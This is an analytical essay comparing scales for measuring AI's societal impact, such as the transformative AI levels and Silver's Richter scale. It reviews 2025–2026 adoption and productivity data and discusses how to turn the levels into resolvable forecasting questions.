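| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
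| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Each point on Silver's scale is supposed to mean ten times the impact and a tenth of the frequency. The descriptions fit this fairly well, with one invention a year at 6, one a decade at 7 and one a century at 8. Continuing the pattern gives one a millennium at 9 and one every ten thousand years at 10, which roughly fits Silver's comparison of a 10 to the beginning of human dominance about twelve thousand years ago. But cars, electricity and the internet are all rated 8 and spread within little more than a century, so either 8s have become more common or some of the scores are too high.

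The claim about impact is harder to defend. Geologists can measure both an earthquake's shaking and its energy, and one point on their scale means ten times the shaking but about thirty-two times the energy. Silver has no equivalent measurement for a technology's impact. Taken literally, his scale implies that a hundred inventions as important as the Post-it note would together matter as much as one at the bottom of electricity's level. It is not clear what anyone could count to check this.

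Without a measurement, people have to argue by comparison. Silver scored blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz thought this was absurd and polled his followers, asking them to compare it with inventions that Silver had scored as 6s. Blockchain lost so badly that he rated it a low 6 at best. The poll was a reasonable check on one person's intuition, but it sampled only his own followers, and a difference of one point is supposed to represent a tenfold difference in impact.

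The scales differ more on nuclear weapons. Silver ranks them above electricity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them one level below electricity and two below the industrial revolution. Silver calls the weapons "an odd case", since their effect on daily life isn't always obvious, but gives them a 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. His rating includes effects they might have, whereas the three-level scheme counts only those they have already had. Silver's placement seems more useful for readers mainly interested in catastrophic risk.

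Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to AI. In 2024, he accepted that AI had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at 7, but thought an 8 was already "baked in" even without major improvements. He was very confident that AI would progress enough to reach about 8.5. He expected any substantial advance beyond that to take AI into the 9s, and then quickly to 10, because AI that important could probably help build something smarter than humans. If he is right, AI would pass through 9 on the way to 10, much as extreme effects in one domain might be a stage on the way to the radical level.

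Silver's scale also has a higher top level than the three-level scheme. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses "Richter 10.0 AI" for a change greater than agriculture or the industrial revolution, comparable only to the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. It predicts that this will require AI that can do almost anything people can, robots that are nearly as capable, and major advances in materials and manufacturing. Radically transformative AI would therefore include both a 9 and a 10. Silver's scale better separates a new industrial revolution from the end of human control, but it is no better for predicting which one is coming.

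### Grading the system instead of its effects

Capability ladders measure what an AI system can do, so they don't have to predict how society will change. The best-known is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. Convergence Analysis explains that the scale has six performance levels, and that a "Competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults. When DeepMind's researchers wrote the paper, they thought that no public system had reached "Competent AGI" and that reaching it might lead to rapid social change.

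This ladder ranks technologies by how skillfully they perform tasks, so it can't rank electricity. Developers can test an AI's skill before release, which gives the ladder a practical advantage over any scale of impact.

However, a high score does not necessarily lead to a large effect. Baily and colleagues point out that people can technically turn lead into gold, but the cost makes it pointless.

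Convergence Analysis suggests that "Competent AGI" plausibly corresponds to the threshold for transformative AI, since a system better than half of skilled adults implies significant automation. But this threshold is much lower than Garfinkel's near-complete automation. The more skilled half of workers could keep their jobs, and the rest might still be cheaper than the system. Capability scales therefore seem most useful as one input to a forecast of impact, alongside estimates of cost, adoption and regulation.

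### The scales compared

In the table, a scale is observable if people could determine a technology's placement by measurement rather than judgment. It is nested if anything at a higher level also meets the conditions for the lower ones. The last column shows whether effects outside the economy can change a technology's placement.

| Scale | Where electricity goes | Observable? | Nested? | Covers non-economic change? |
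|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of transformative AI | Middle level | Partly; irreversibility and breadth take judgment | Only the top two levels | Yes |
| Garfinkel's two tiers | General purpose, probably not revolutionary | Partly; economists can estimate how much work machines do | Yes | No, though he expects such effects |
| Baily and colleagues' classes | General purpose | Partly; surveys and prices help, but lasting growth shows only in hindsight | No; an invention can belong to two classes | No |
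| Trammell and Korinek's growth paths | No change of path | Yes, after years of data | No; the paths are alternatives | No |
| Davidson's 30% threshold | Far below it | Yes, once growth figures appear | Only one line | No |
| Silver's Richter scale | 8 out of 10 | No | No; each invention gets one score | Yes |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Nowhere | Yes, often before release | Yes, by performance | No; it grades abilities, not effects |

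## Which level has today's AI reached?

By November 2026, AI had probably begun to change a few domains in ways that will be hard to undo. It had not yet brought the broad change expected of transformative AI, and there was no sign of radically transformative AI. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define the levels by what an AI technology has the *potential* to do, not by what it has done so far. By that standard, there is a good case that the language models behind ChatGPT and most new business software are already transformative.

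Today's AI also has no single level, because the scheme grades each technology or application separately. The table therefore gives two verdicts for each candidate, along with the fact that would do most to settle its level.

| Level and candidate | Does it have the potential? | Has the change happened? | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: surveillance | Yes | Not shown to be irreversible | Whether such a system outlasts the government that built it |
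| Narrow: autonomous weapons | Yes, the clearest case | Warfare has changed, perhaps for good | Whether states could agree to give them up and check that others had |
| Narrow: software development | Yes | A large change, still mostly reversible | How well teams work after losing access to AI |
| Middle: language models | Plausibly | No | A rise in productivity in many sectors that economists can trace to AI |
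| Radical: advanced general systems | Disputed | No | A lasting acceleration in growth or invention |

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could reach the narrow level without further technical advances if people used existing systems more widely. They suggested that AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and state power. But they noted that any government with enough money could already watch its population closely, and that whether this permanently weakened dissent depended more on politics than on technology.

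Democracies can restrict the technology. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for suspects in serious crimes. The change is therefore reversible in these places, at least for now.

Authoritarian states are harder to judge. The people who most want to remove the cameras lack the resources to do so, because the cameras help to control them. East Germany offers some hope, because its secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 and East Germans dissolved it within months of the fall of the Berlin Wall. But AI could make such a collapse less likely, because a state that needs fewer people to watch its citizens has fewer officers who might refuse orders in a crisis. The potential for lock-in is clear enough for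 the narrow level, but the evidence that anyone has already been locked in is much weaker.

Autonomous weapons are a stronger candidate for narrowly transformative AI. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones whose software steers them to a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. An army that gave up this software while its enemy kept it would lose more drones than the enemy. The same kind of change in incentives made the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare irreversible.

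States have given up a weapon together before. Most countries have joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Autonomy in weapons would be harder to ban. Inspectors can count chemical shells, but a state could delete the targeting program from its drones before an inspection and reinstall it soon after.

Drones have so far changed how armies fight, whereas nuclear weapons changed whether great powers fight each other at all. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's expectation that drone swarms would alter conflict "in a way analogous to nuclear weapons". Autonomous weapons can still reach the narrow level, because it doesn't require a change that large.

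### Software development

Businesses now use AI most heavily in software development, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did not list as a candidate for the narrow level. Ramp, an American company that processes business payments, tracks the AI spending of more than 85,000 firms. In October 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026), engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending whose purpose Ramp could identify.

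In an early experiment that Baily and colleagues cite, programmers with access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task almost 56% faster. The amount of software that users get may grow by less, because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and persuade someone to use it, and AI may not speed up these steps as much.

For the narrow level, however, the size of the change matters less than whether anyone could undo it. Engineering departments' payments for AI have fallen since a peak in the summer, but this is weak evidence that programmers are returning to their old methods. The average price of processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, fell by 21% in a month, and Inc. Russia reports that firms' use of AI is growing faster than their spending.

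A single company could still stop using AI for coding, since most of its experienced programmers learned their trade before these tools existed and it still has its old code. Stopping will become harder as new programmers train with AI from the start and companies accumulate code that no employee has read closely. Reversing the change across the whole industry already looks very hard, because anyone can keep a copy of a model released for download, and a firm that gave up the tools would fear falling behind its competitors.

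A US Chamber of Commerce survey gives some evidence of how much small businesses in general depend on AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78% of the small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in showing that restrictions would hurt businesses. Even at face value, the answers show that AI is useful to these firms, not that it is necessary. A firm that would grow more slowly without AI can still operate without it, while most firms could not operate for long without electricity.

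Few small firms have built AI deeply into their work. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business training programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners are probably more ambitious than most, so integration among all small firms may be even lower.

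AI could therefore change software development in a practically irreversible way, and this change has probably begun. The best evidence would come from teams that lose access to AI for several months. The change would still be reversible for teams that returned to their earlier pace, but not for those that could no longer maintain their own products.

### How broadly firms use AI

Language models are the main candidate for the middle level, which requires effects on most of the important aspects of life and society. Statisticians measure business adoption most often, but it is only a rough guide to such broad effects, because a technology can change family life or politics without appearing in company surveys.

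Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share answering "yes" rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's analysis of the Census data. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six recent surveys.

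Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". About 12% of large firms said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader question by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the change in wording.

The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "yes" fell to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the confusion. If every firm that didn't know was using AI, adoption would be about 38%.

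AI use also varies greatly between sectors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large firms in its member countries used AI in 2025. According to *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), an article on the figures in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, use was highest in information technology, professional services and finance, and still low in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants. The OECD expects about 45% of firms, and more than 80% of large ones, to use AI by the end of the decade. Language models already have some effect in most sectors, but it is much more doubtful that they have "impacted" those sectors, as the definition requires.

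Most firms that use AI don't use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In Ramp's payment data for October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that this top 1%, which includes many technology companies, financial firms and start-ups, provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from firms in the sample.

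However, AI use is beginning to spread. Customer support rose from 0.8% of AI spending in June to 13.3% in October. If other ordinary office work followed at roughly that speed, the case that AI has reached the middle level could be much stronger within a year or two.

### Is there a productivity bonus?

American productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. This could be the productivity bonus that would mark the middle level, Transformative AI, but there is little evidence that AI is the main reason.

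Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This 0.7-percentage-point increase is larger than electricity's average contribution to American growth between 1899 and 1929. If AI had caused all of it, there would be a strong case that today's AI has reached the middle level.

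The timing doesn't fit, because this period began three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic. Productivity growth also hasn't sped up as firms have adopted AI. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives early estimates of 3.0% for 2024 and 2.2% for 2025, so the latest figure of 2.1% is the lowest of the three. Quarterly figures are noisier still. The 3.6% annual rate for the third quarter of 2026 may also be revised, since statisticians had just changed the previous quarter's rate from 1.4% to 2.1%.

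When US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, economists said that AI investment was boosting output while hiring slowed, according to ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised*. But investing in AI is different from benefiting from its use, and a productivity bonus has to come from the firms that use it. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever does useful work with the computers inside. Laying track raised output in the same way during railway booms.

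Those firms report little effect from AI so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits. Many respondents, mostly large companies, did credit AI with lower costs in some parts of the business.

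This is about what one would expect from such light use. Suppose everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and became 14% more productive during those hours, as call-centre workers did in a study that Baily and colleagues cite. Each person would save about 0.2 hours a week, or roughly half a percent of their working time. A one-off gain that small, spread over several years, would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

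The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, fairly close to electricity's average of 0.56. Their forecasts are not strong evidence, especially since their firms have seen no effect yet. But if they are right and the gains reach most sectors, AI could be adding about as much to productivity growth by 2029 as electricity once did, without anything dramatic happening.

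A lag could therefore be hiding the bonus. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect, and generative AI has been in wide use for only four. But today's figures would look the same whether the gains were late or never coming. The best place to look for a difference is among the heaviest users. If the 1% of firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee on AI pulled clearly ahead of similar firms in output and profits, a lag would become the better explanation for the missing gains at other firms. If they hadn't pulled ahead after several years, a lag would start to look less plausible.

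AI does not yet seem to have brought the change described by the middle level, transformative AI. Language models plausibly have the potential to do so, since they are useful in many kinds of work, are quickly getting cheaper and are spreading beyond programming.

### What the radical level would look like

If AI had brought radical change, growth in output per person would have moved well outside its usual range and stayed there, or inventors in many fields would be working permanently faster. Machines would probably also be doing most economically relevant work, which is the scheme's example of such change.

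None of this is visible in the economic data. Productivity growth of 2.1% is ordinary. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI said it had not changed how many people they employed, while 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. American employers had about 7.5 million job openings in September 2026.

Workers' share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Growth economists would expect this share to collapse if machines were replacing labour in general. But it has been falling slowly since about 2000, well before language models, and economists have blamed many other things, including globalisation and the growing power of large firms. It would take a much faster fall, over several years, to suggest that AI was changing the basic structure of the economy.

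AI could also reach the radical level by automating a large part of science, a possible route that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone took from Karnofsky. AI systems already help with research in several fields, but no one has yet observed a lasting increase in the pace of science as a whole. Such an increase would take years to confirm and might show up in medicine or materials before it showed up in GDP. Someone who expects it soon could reasonably say that AI already has radical potential, but they would be relying much more on a forecast about future systems than on evidence about current ones.

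### Did Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect this?

In their 2021 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that AI at the middle level would arise over the next decade. Five years later, it has not arrived. This is only weak evidence against them, since they claimed only that it was plausible, and even a full decade without it wouldn't strictly prove them wrong. Their support for the date was also thin, since the survey they cited, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked researchers when machines would outperform humans, not when AI would affect most of society.

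Their guesses about the technology are easier to check. They named two candidates for the middle level, scaled language models and offline reinforcement learning, and said AI researchers would probably find language models more plausible. Language models have since become the basis of nearly all the AI that the surveys above measure, while offline reinforcement learning has had much less commercial effect. Reinforcement learning has become important again, but mostly for training language models to reason and carry out tasks.

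Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone came closer to describing today's AI with an idea they offered for the radical level: systems that combined language interfaces with "powerful decision-making engines" and could eventually replace most current jobs. Today's AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are a recognisable early version of this combination. They have arrived while the productivity bonus is still missing, so the technology for the top level may be developing before the effects of the middle level have appeared. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warned that radical change might come without lower-level effects to signal it, but the present evidence is far too weak to say that this is happening.

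By 2024, Gruetzemacher seemed to think that AI was beginning to reach the middle level. The paper on the Intelligence Rising game, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, says that transformative AI "could be considered with what we are beginning to see now from generative AI". It attributes this view to the original article, but that article appeared before ChatGPT, so the view is better read as a later judgment by one of the scheme's creators. The judgment is reasonable about AI's potential, but as a claim about its effects it was premature in 2024 and still seems so now.

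### The case that AI is evolutionary

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, took the opposite view in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). ITIF doubts that AI will match the impact of electricity, which gave people lighting, refrigerators, washing machines, air conditioning, broadcasting and eventually computers. It argues that for most consumers, moving from an offline world to the mobile internet was a much larger change than moving from Google searches to AI prompts.

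It argues that the ideas behind AI are old. Alan Turing was writing about the power of algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and recent progress owes more to plentiful data and cheap computing than to any fundamental breakthrough. This is a fair correction to the idea that AI appeared suddenly in 2022, but it has little bearing on the scheme, because a technology can develop slowly and still change society irreversibly. Electricity did so, even though the first commercial power stations opened about fifty years after Michael Faraday discovered how to generate it from magnetism in 1831.

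ITIF also points out that people still have to oversee AI in most complex fields, and that AI alone cannot grow food, build roads or fix plumbing. This objection is stronger because it is about breadth, and it matches the low rates of AI adoption in construction, transport and hospitality. Robots might change that, but language models by themselves would mostly affect these sectors through paperwork and planning. Someone could reasonably conclude that language models will never reach "most important aspects of life" and belong between the narrowly transformative and transformative levels.

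The deepest disagreement is about whether to assess AI as part of computing or as a technology in its own right. ITIF treats digital computing as the general purpose technology, and AI as the latest in a long line of products that includes the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. On this view, much of what AI achieves belongs to computing, which is widely considered transformative, and only what AI adds to computing counts towards its level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assess AI separately. Both approaches are defensible, and adoption or productivity figures could not show which is right.

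ITIF concludes that rules for an evolutionary technology should also change gradually. The history alone doesn't justify this, because the scheme's lowest level includes changes that are small in scope but permanent. Gradual regulation is suitable when people can correct a technology's effects later, but much less so for autonomous weapons, even if AI matters less to the economy than electricity.

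### Where two careful judges would still disagree

People who accept every figure above can still grade today's AI differently, depending on how they read "potential" in the definitions. Someone who thinks a realistic path to a change is enough would call language models transformative today, and probably radically transformative too, because agents that write software and help with research could plausibly lead to much more capable systems. Someone who thinks the evidence so far must make the change likely would call autonomous weapons narrowly transformative and leave language models ungraded until more firms report gains.

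The two judges disagree because of the word "potential", and more data on adoption or productivity would help only slowly. The first would lower her grade only if evidence showed that a path to the change was closed, while the second would raise his only if evidence showed that the change was coming.

If they agreed to drop the word and grade only what AI has already done, both would reject the middle level for now. They could still disagree about the narrow level, because they would have to decide how much effort a reversal must take before a change counts as "practically irreversible". With drones, for instance, one might argue that the destruction of chemical weapons shows that determined states can give up a whole class of arms, and the other might reply that no inspector can confirm that a program has been deleted.

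## Do the levels make forecasts clearer?

Naming a level makes a forecast clearer than writing only "transformative AI", because the level gives some idea of how large a change the forecaster expects. But none of the levels, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define them, would work as a forecasting question. The definitions don't specify a date or a judge, and the words "potential" and "practically irreversible" are very hard to check against events.

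### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question needs a resolution criterion, which is the observable fact that settles it, together with a date and someone to judge the result. Forecasters need all of these so that they can be wrong in a measurable way. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If she really believes 80%, her expected score is 0.16. Exaggerating to 95% would worsen it to about 0.18, so she can expect to score best by reporting what she believes. But if people can't agree on o, they can't score the forecasts or learn whose to trust.

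*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, that puts questions of this kind to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The answer is the highest share of the problems that any AI model has solved by a given date, as reported by Epoch AI, which created them. If Epoch's figures were unavailable, the organisers would decide with at least three outside experts. Even with this much care, the organisers had to drop a question about AI tutors in schools because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

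The levels don't include dates, but these are easy to add, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list timing among the questions for future research. They also don't say who should decide which level applies, but they suggest combining the opinions of many experts, since claims about which AI will lead to which level are "likely to be highly subjective and uncertain".

The word "potential" is a bigger problem, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what a technology has the potential to do. A forecaster therefore has to replace "has the potential to lead to" with "has led to".

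The last criterion, irreversibility, takes time to judge. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply their test at the point when a change "can be said to exist or to have occurred", and they specify in a footnote that the change must no longer be ongoing. A judge would therefore have to wait for the change to finish, and then presumably wait longer to see whether anyone managed to undo it. If a question closed in 2035 while AI was still spreading, the judge could not yet apply the criterion. Moving the date to 2060 would help the judge, but forecasters would get no feedback for decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets already struggle with distant questions because bettors' money is tied up until the answer is known.

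### Identical beliefs, very different forecasts

Suppose that two economists, Ana and Ben, agree completely about future growth. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Average growth of the world economy, 2041–45 | Probability, according to both |
|---|---|
| Above 4% a year | 50% |
| Above 10% a year | 12% |
| Above 30% a year | 3% |

Suppose Ana and Ben give the same probabilities for how fast the economy will grow by 2045, and assume for simplicity that only AI could push growth above 4%. A journalist asks them how likely transformative AI is by then. Ana counts any growth above 4% as transformative and says 50%. Ben counts only growth above 30% and says 3%. The journalist reports that Ana is an enthusiast and Ben a sceptic, but because they agree about growth, no outcome could show that one of them understood the future better.

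Both thresholds are realistic. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often treat transformative AI as AI that speeds up growth tenfold, which would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. Ana's threshold is much closer to the everyday meaning of "transformative", though the world economy grew faster than 4% in most years of the 1960s.

The confusion can also hide a disagreement. If Ana meant a 12% chance of growth above 4% and Ben meant a 12% chance of growth above 10%, the journalist would report that they agreed. But Ben must think growth above 4% is at least 12% likely, and probably much more likely than that.

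The levels would help the journalist see that Ana and Ben were answering different questions, because Ana would say she meant the middle level and Ben would say he meant the radical one. Naming a level also makes clear that the forecast is about the breadth of the change as well as its size, and which historical changes to compare it with.

However, the definitions of the top two levels don't include growth figures. The indicator for the middle level is a "pervasive increase in economic productivity", and the radical level requires "radical changes" to measures of progress. A third economist, Carla, might share Ana and Ben's beliefs but think that growth above 10% is radical enough. She would give the radical level 12%, while Ben gave it 3%. The highest forecast would then be four times the lowest, down from about seventeen times, which is an improvement but still leaves plenty of room for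 confusion.

The best way to make the forecast clearer is to publish the whole table, so that readers can apply whatever threshold they like. The table implies a 50% chance of growth at or below 4%, 38% for growth between 4% and 10%, 9% for growth between 10% and 30%, and 3% for anything faster. A table like this only works for changes that someone can measure, so the levels are still useful for changes in political power or family life.

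### A check on inconsistent forecasts

Anything at the radical level must also meet the criteria for the middle level. For any given date, then:

P(radical level) ≤ P(middle level or higher)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of reaching the radical level by 2045 and a 15% chance of reaching the middle level. These figures are inconsistent as stated, because reaching the radical level also means reaching the middle one. The forecaster most likely meant a 15% chance of reaching the middle level and no higher, which would make the chance of reaching at least the middle level 35%.

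The corrected figures, 35% for the middle level and 20% for the radical level, imply that AI as important as electricity would have a 57% chance (20 ÷ 35) of becoming as important as the industrial revolution. He may have good reasons for this, but most general purpose technologies never became that important, and he might lower his estimate once he saw what it implied.

The same check applies to years. Someone who gives the radical level even odds by 2045 must give the middle level at least even odds by then. This holds even if radical change comes without lower-level effects to signal it, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn it might, because AI that jumped straight to the radical level would reach both levels at once.

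The narrow level is not part of this nesting. A single technology can't be at both the narrow and middle levels, so the probabilities of those two levels can't add up to more than 100%. But a forecast about AI in general covers many technologies. Someone could consistently give a 90% chance that some AI system will permanently change warfare alone and a 60% chance that another will change most of society.

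Expert surveys suggest that forecasts need checks of this kind. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when they would do so at every job. The median answers were 45 years and 120 years, although *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the two questions as logically equivalent. The gap remained in the 2023 survey, with medians of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date covers economic deployment as well as ability, which would make the gap reasonable. If the questions really were equivalent, though, the wording alone moved the median by about seventy years. The nesting rule can't prevent this, but showing each respondent both questions side by side might.

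### A survey that graded AI without the word

Gruetzemacher had used a graded scale for AI before he and Whittlestone defined their levels. In the summer of 2018, he, Paradice and Lee approached people for a survey at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller conference on human-level AI in Prague. They sent the survey to 406 people and received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

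They were interested in transformative AI but deliberately left the term out of the questionnaire. They asked when it would be feasible for AI to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They asked this both for many specialised systems working collectively and for a single "broadly capable" system. Each respondent estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

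| What AI could do | Median years to a 10% chance | Median years to a 50% chance | Median years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of paid tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of paid tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of paid tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of paid tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Counting from 2018, the dates forecast with 50% probability range from 2028 for AI doing half of all paid tasks to 2068 for nearly all of them. If someone reported only one date for transformative AI, it could differ by forty years depending on which threshold they chose.

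The median dates are consistent, since no harder threshold comes before an easier one, but the mean dates are not. The mean date for a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks was 65 years away for many systems and 61 for a single system, even though a single system that could do all those tasks would also meet the threshold for many systems. A few very late answers probably explain this, along with the different numbers of people whose answers amounted to "never". Experts in AI also aren't necessarily experienced forecasters. Of the 157 respondents whom Gruetzemacher and his colleagues counted as experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one of four uncertain near-term events.

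Forecasts of the percentage of tasks AI can do would also be difficult to resolve, although they look more precise than the three levels. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% by 2023. It is still hard to say whether the 2023 forecast was right, because nobody keeps a list of all paid tasks. Answers about the present and the next five and ten years were spread over the whole range of possibilities. If experts disagree that much about the present, they will probably also disagree about whether a forecast came true.

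The survey was also about AI's capabilities rather than its effects. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues acknowledged that their study was not designed to support conclusions about economic impact, yet they concluded that people should expect "transformative societal impact by the end of the decade". That conclusion assumes employers would adopt the systems quickly. Apart from the pandemic, society in 2020 looked much as it had in 2018, though the date would be 2028 if they meant ten years from the survey.

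### Three dates for the same level

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse:

- **Capability existence**, when a system that can do something first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment**, when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- **The onset of societal transformation**, when AI begins to have a measurable and significant effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

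A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A level doesn't indicate which of these dates a forecaster means. "Potential" suggests the first, because a system has its potential as soon as it exists. "Change" suggests the last, the start of Sarma and colleagues' final stage, when the effects first become measurable. If the change must also be practically irreversible, the relevant date is later still. "AI will reach the middle level by 2030" could mean that a laboratory will have the necessary system by then, or that a government will no longer be able to undo its effects.

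Electricity took decades to transform society, so a forecaster in 1880 who knew exactly how important it would become could still have been wrong by a generation about when that would happen.

The delay between an AI capability and its impact may be quite different from that of earlier technologies, so adding a standard delay to a capability forecast could be misleading. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment. But most firms that use AI still use it lightly.

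They also report that most forecasting methods predict capability, and few predict deployment or transformation. Most of the well-known "timelines" for advanced AI are therefore not forecasts of any level, even when people quoting them call the result "transformative AI". A forecaster could avoid this by giving a date for each stage, for instance "a system able to bring middle-level change by 2030, in wide use by 2034, with measurable effects in most sectors by 2042".

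### The LEAP question about past technologies

A question in the LEAP survey comes closest to a repeated forecast of the levels. In the first round, in summer 2025, the organisers asked panelists for the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040 would match each point from 5 to 10 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Electricity is an 8 on that scale, and LEAP's examples of a 9 included the printing press and the industrial revolution.

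The organisers repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The table gives the average forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions.

| AI's impact by the end of 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower, such as credit cards (the remainder) | 30% | 34.5% |
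| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Adding the rows gives a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity and a 35% chance that it will be at least as important as agriculture. These are probably the best available proxies for the transformative and radically transformative levels. The second is less reliable because Silver also gives nuclear weapons a 9, so a panelist who expected AI to have a similar effect could have chosen 9 even though the three-level scheme would call that narrowly transformative.

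Repeating the question showed how opinions changed. In 2025, the experts gave a 32% chance of a 9 or higher, and the general public gave 22%. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts changed little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full point. A question about "transformative AI" without the comparisons might have shown the same shift, but nobody could have told whether the panelists had changed their expectations of AI or their interpretation of the term.

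The same round included a question about AGI, defined strictly as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel therefore thinks AI is much more likely to match electricity by 2040 than to be AGI by then. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it supports Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's view that very large changes could come well before human-level machines.

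#### Who decides in 2040?

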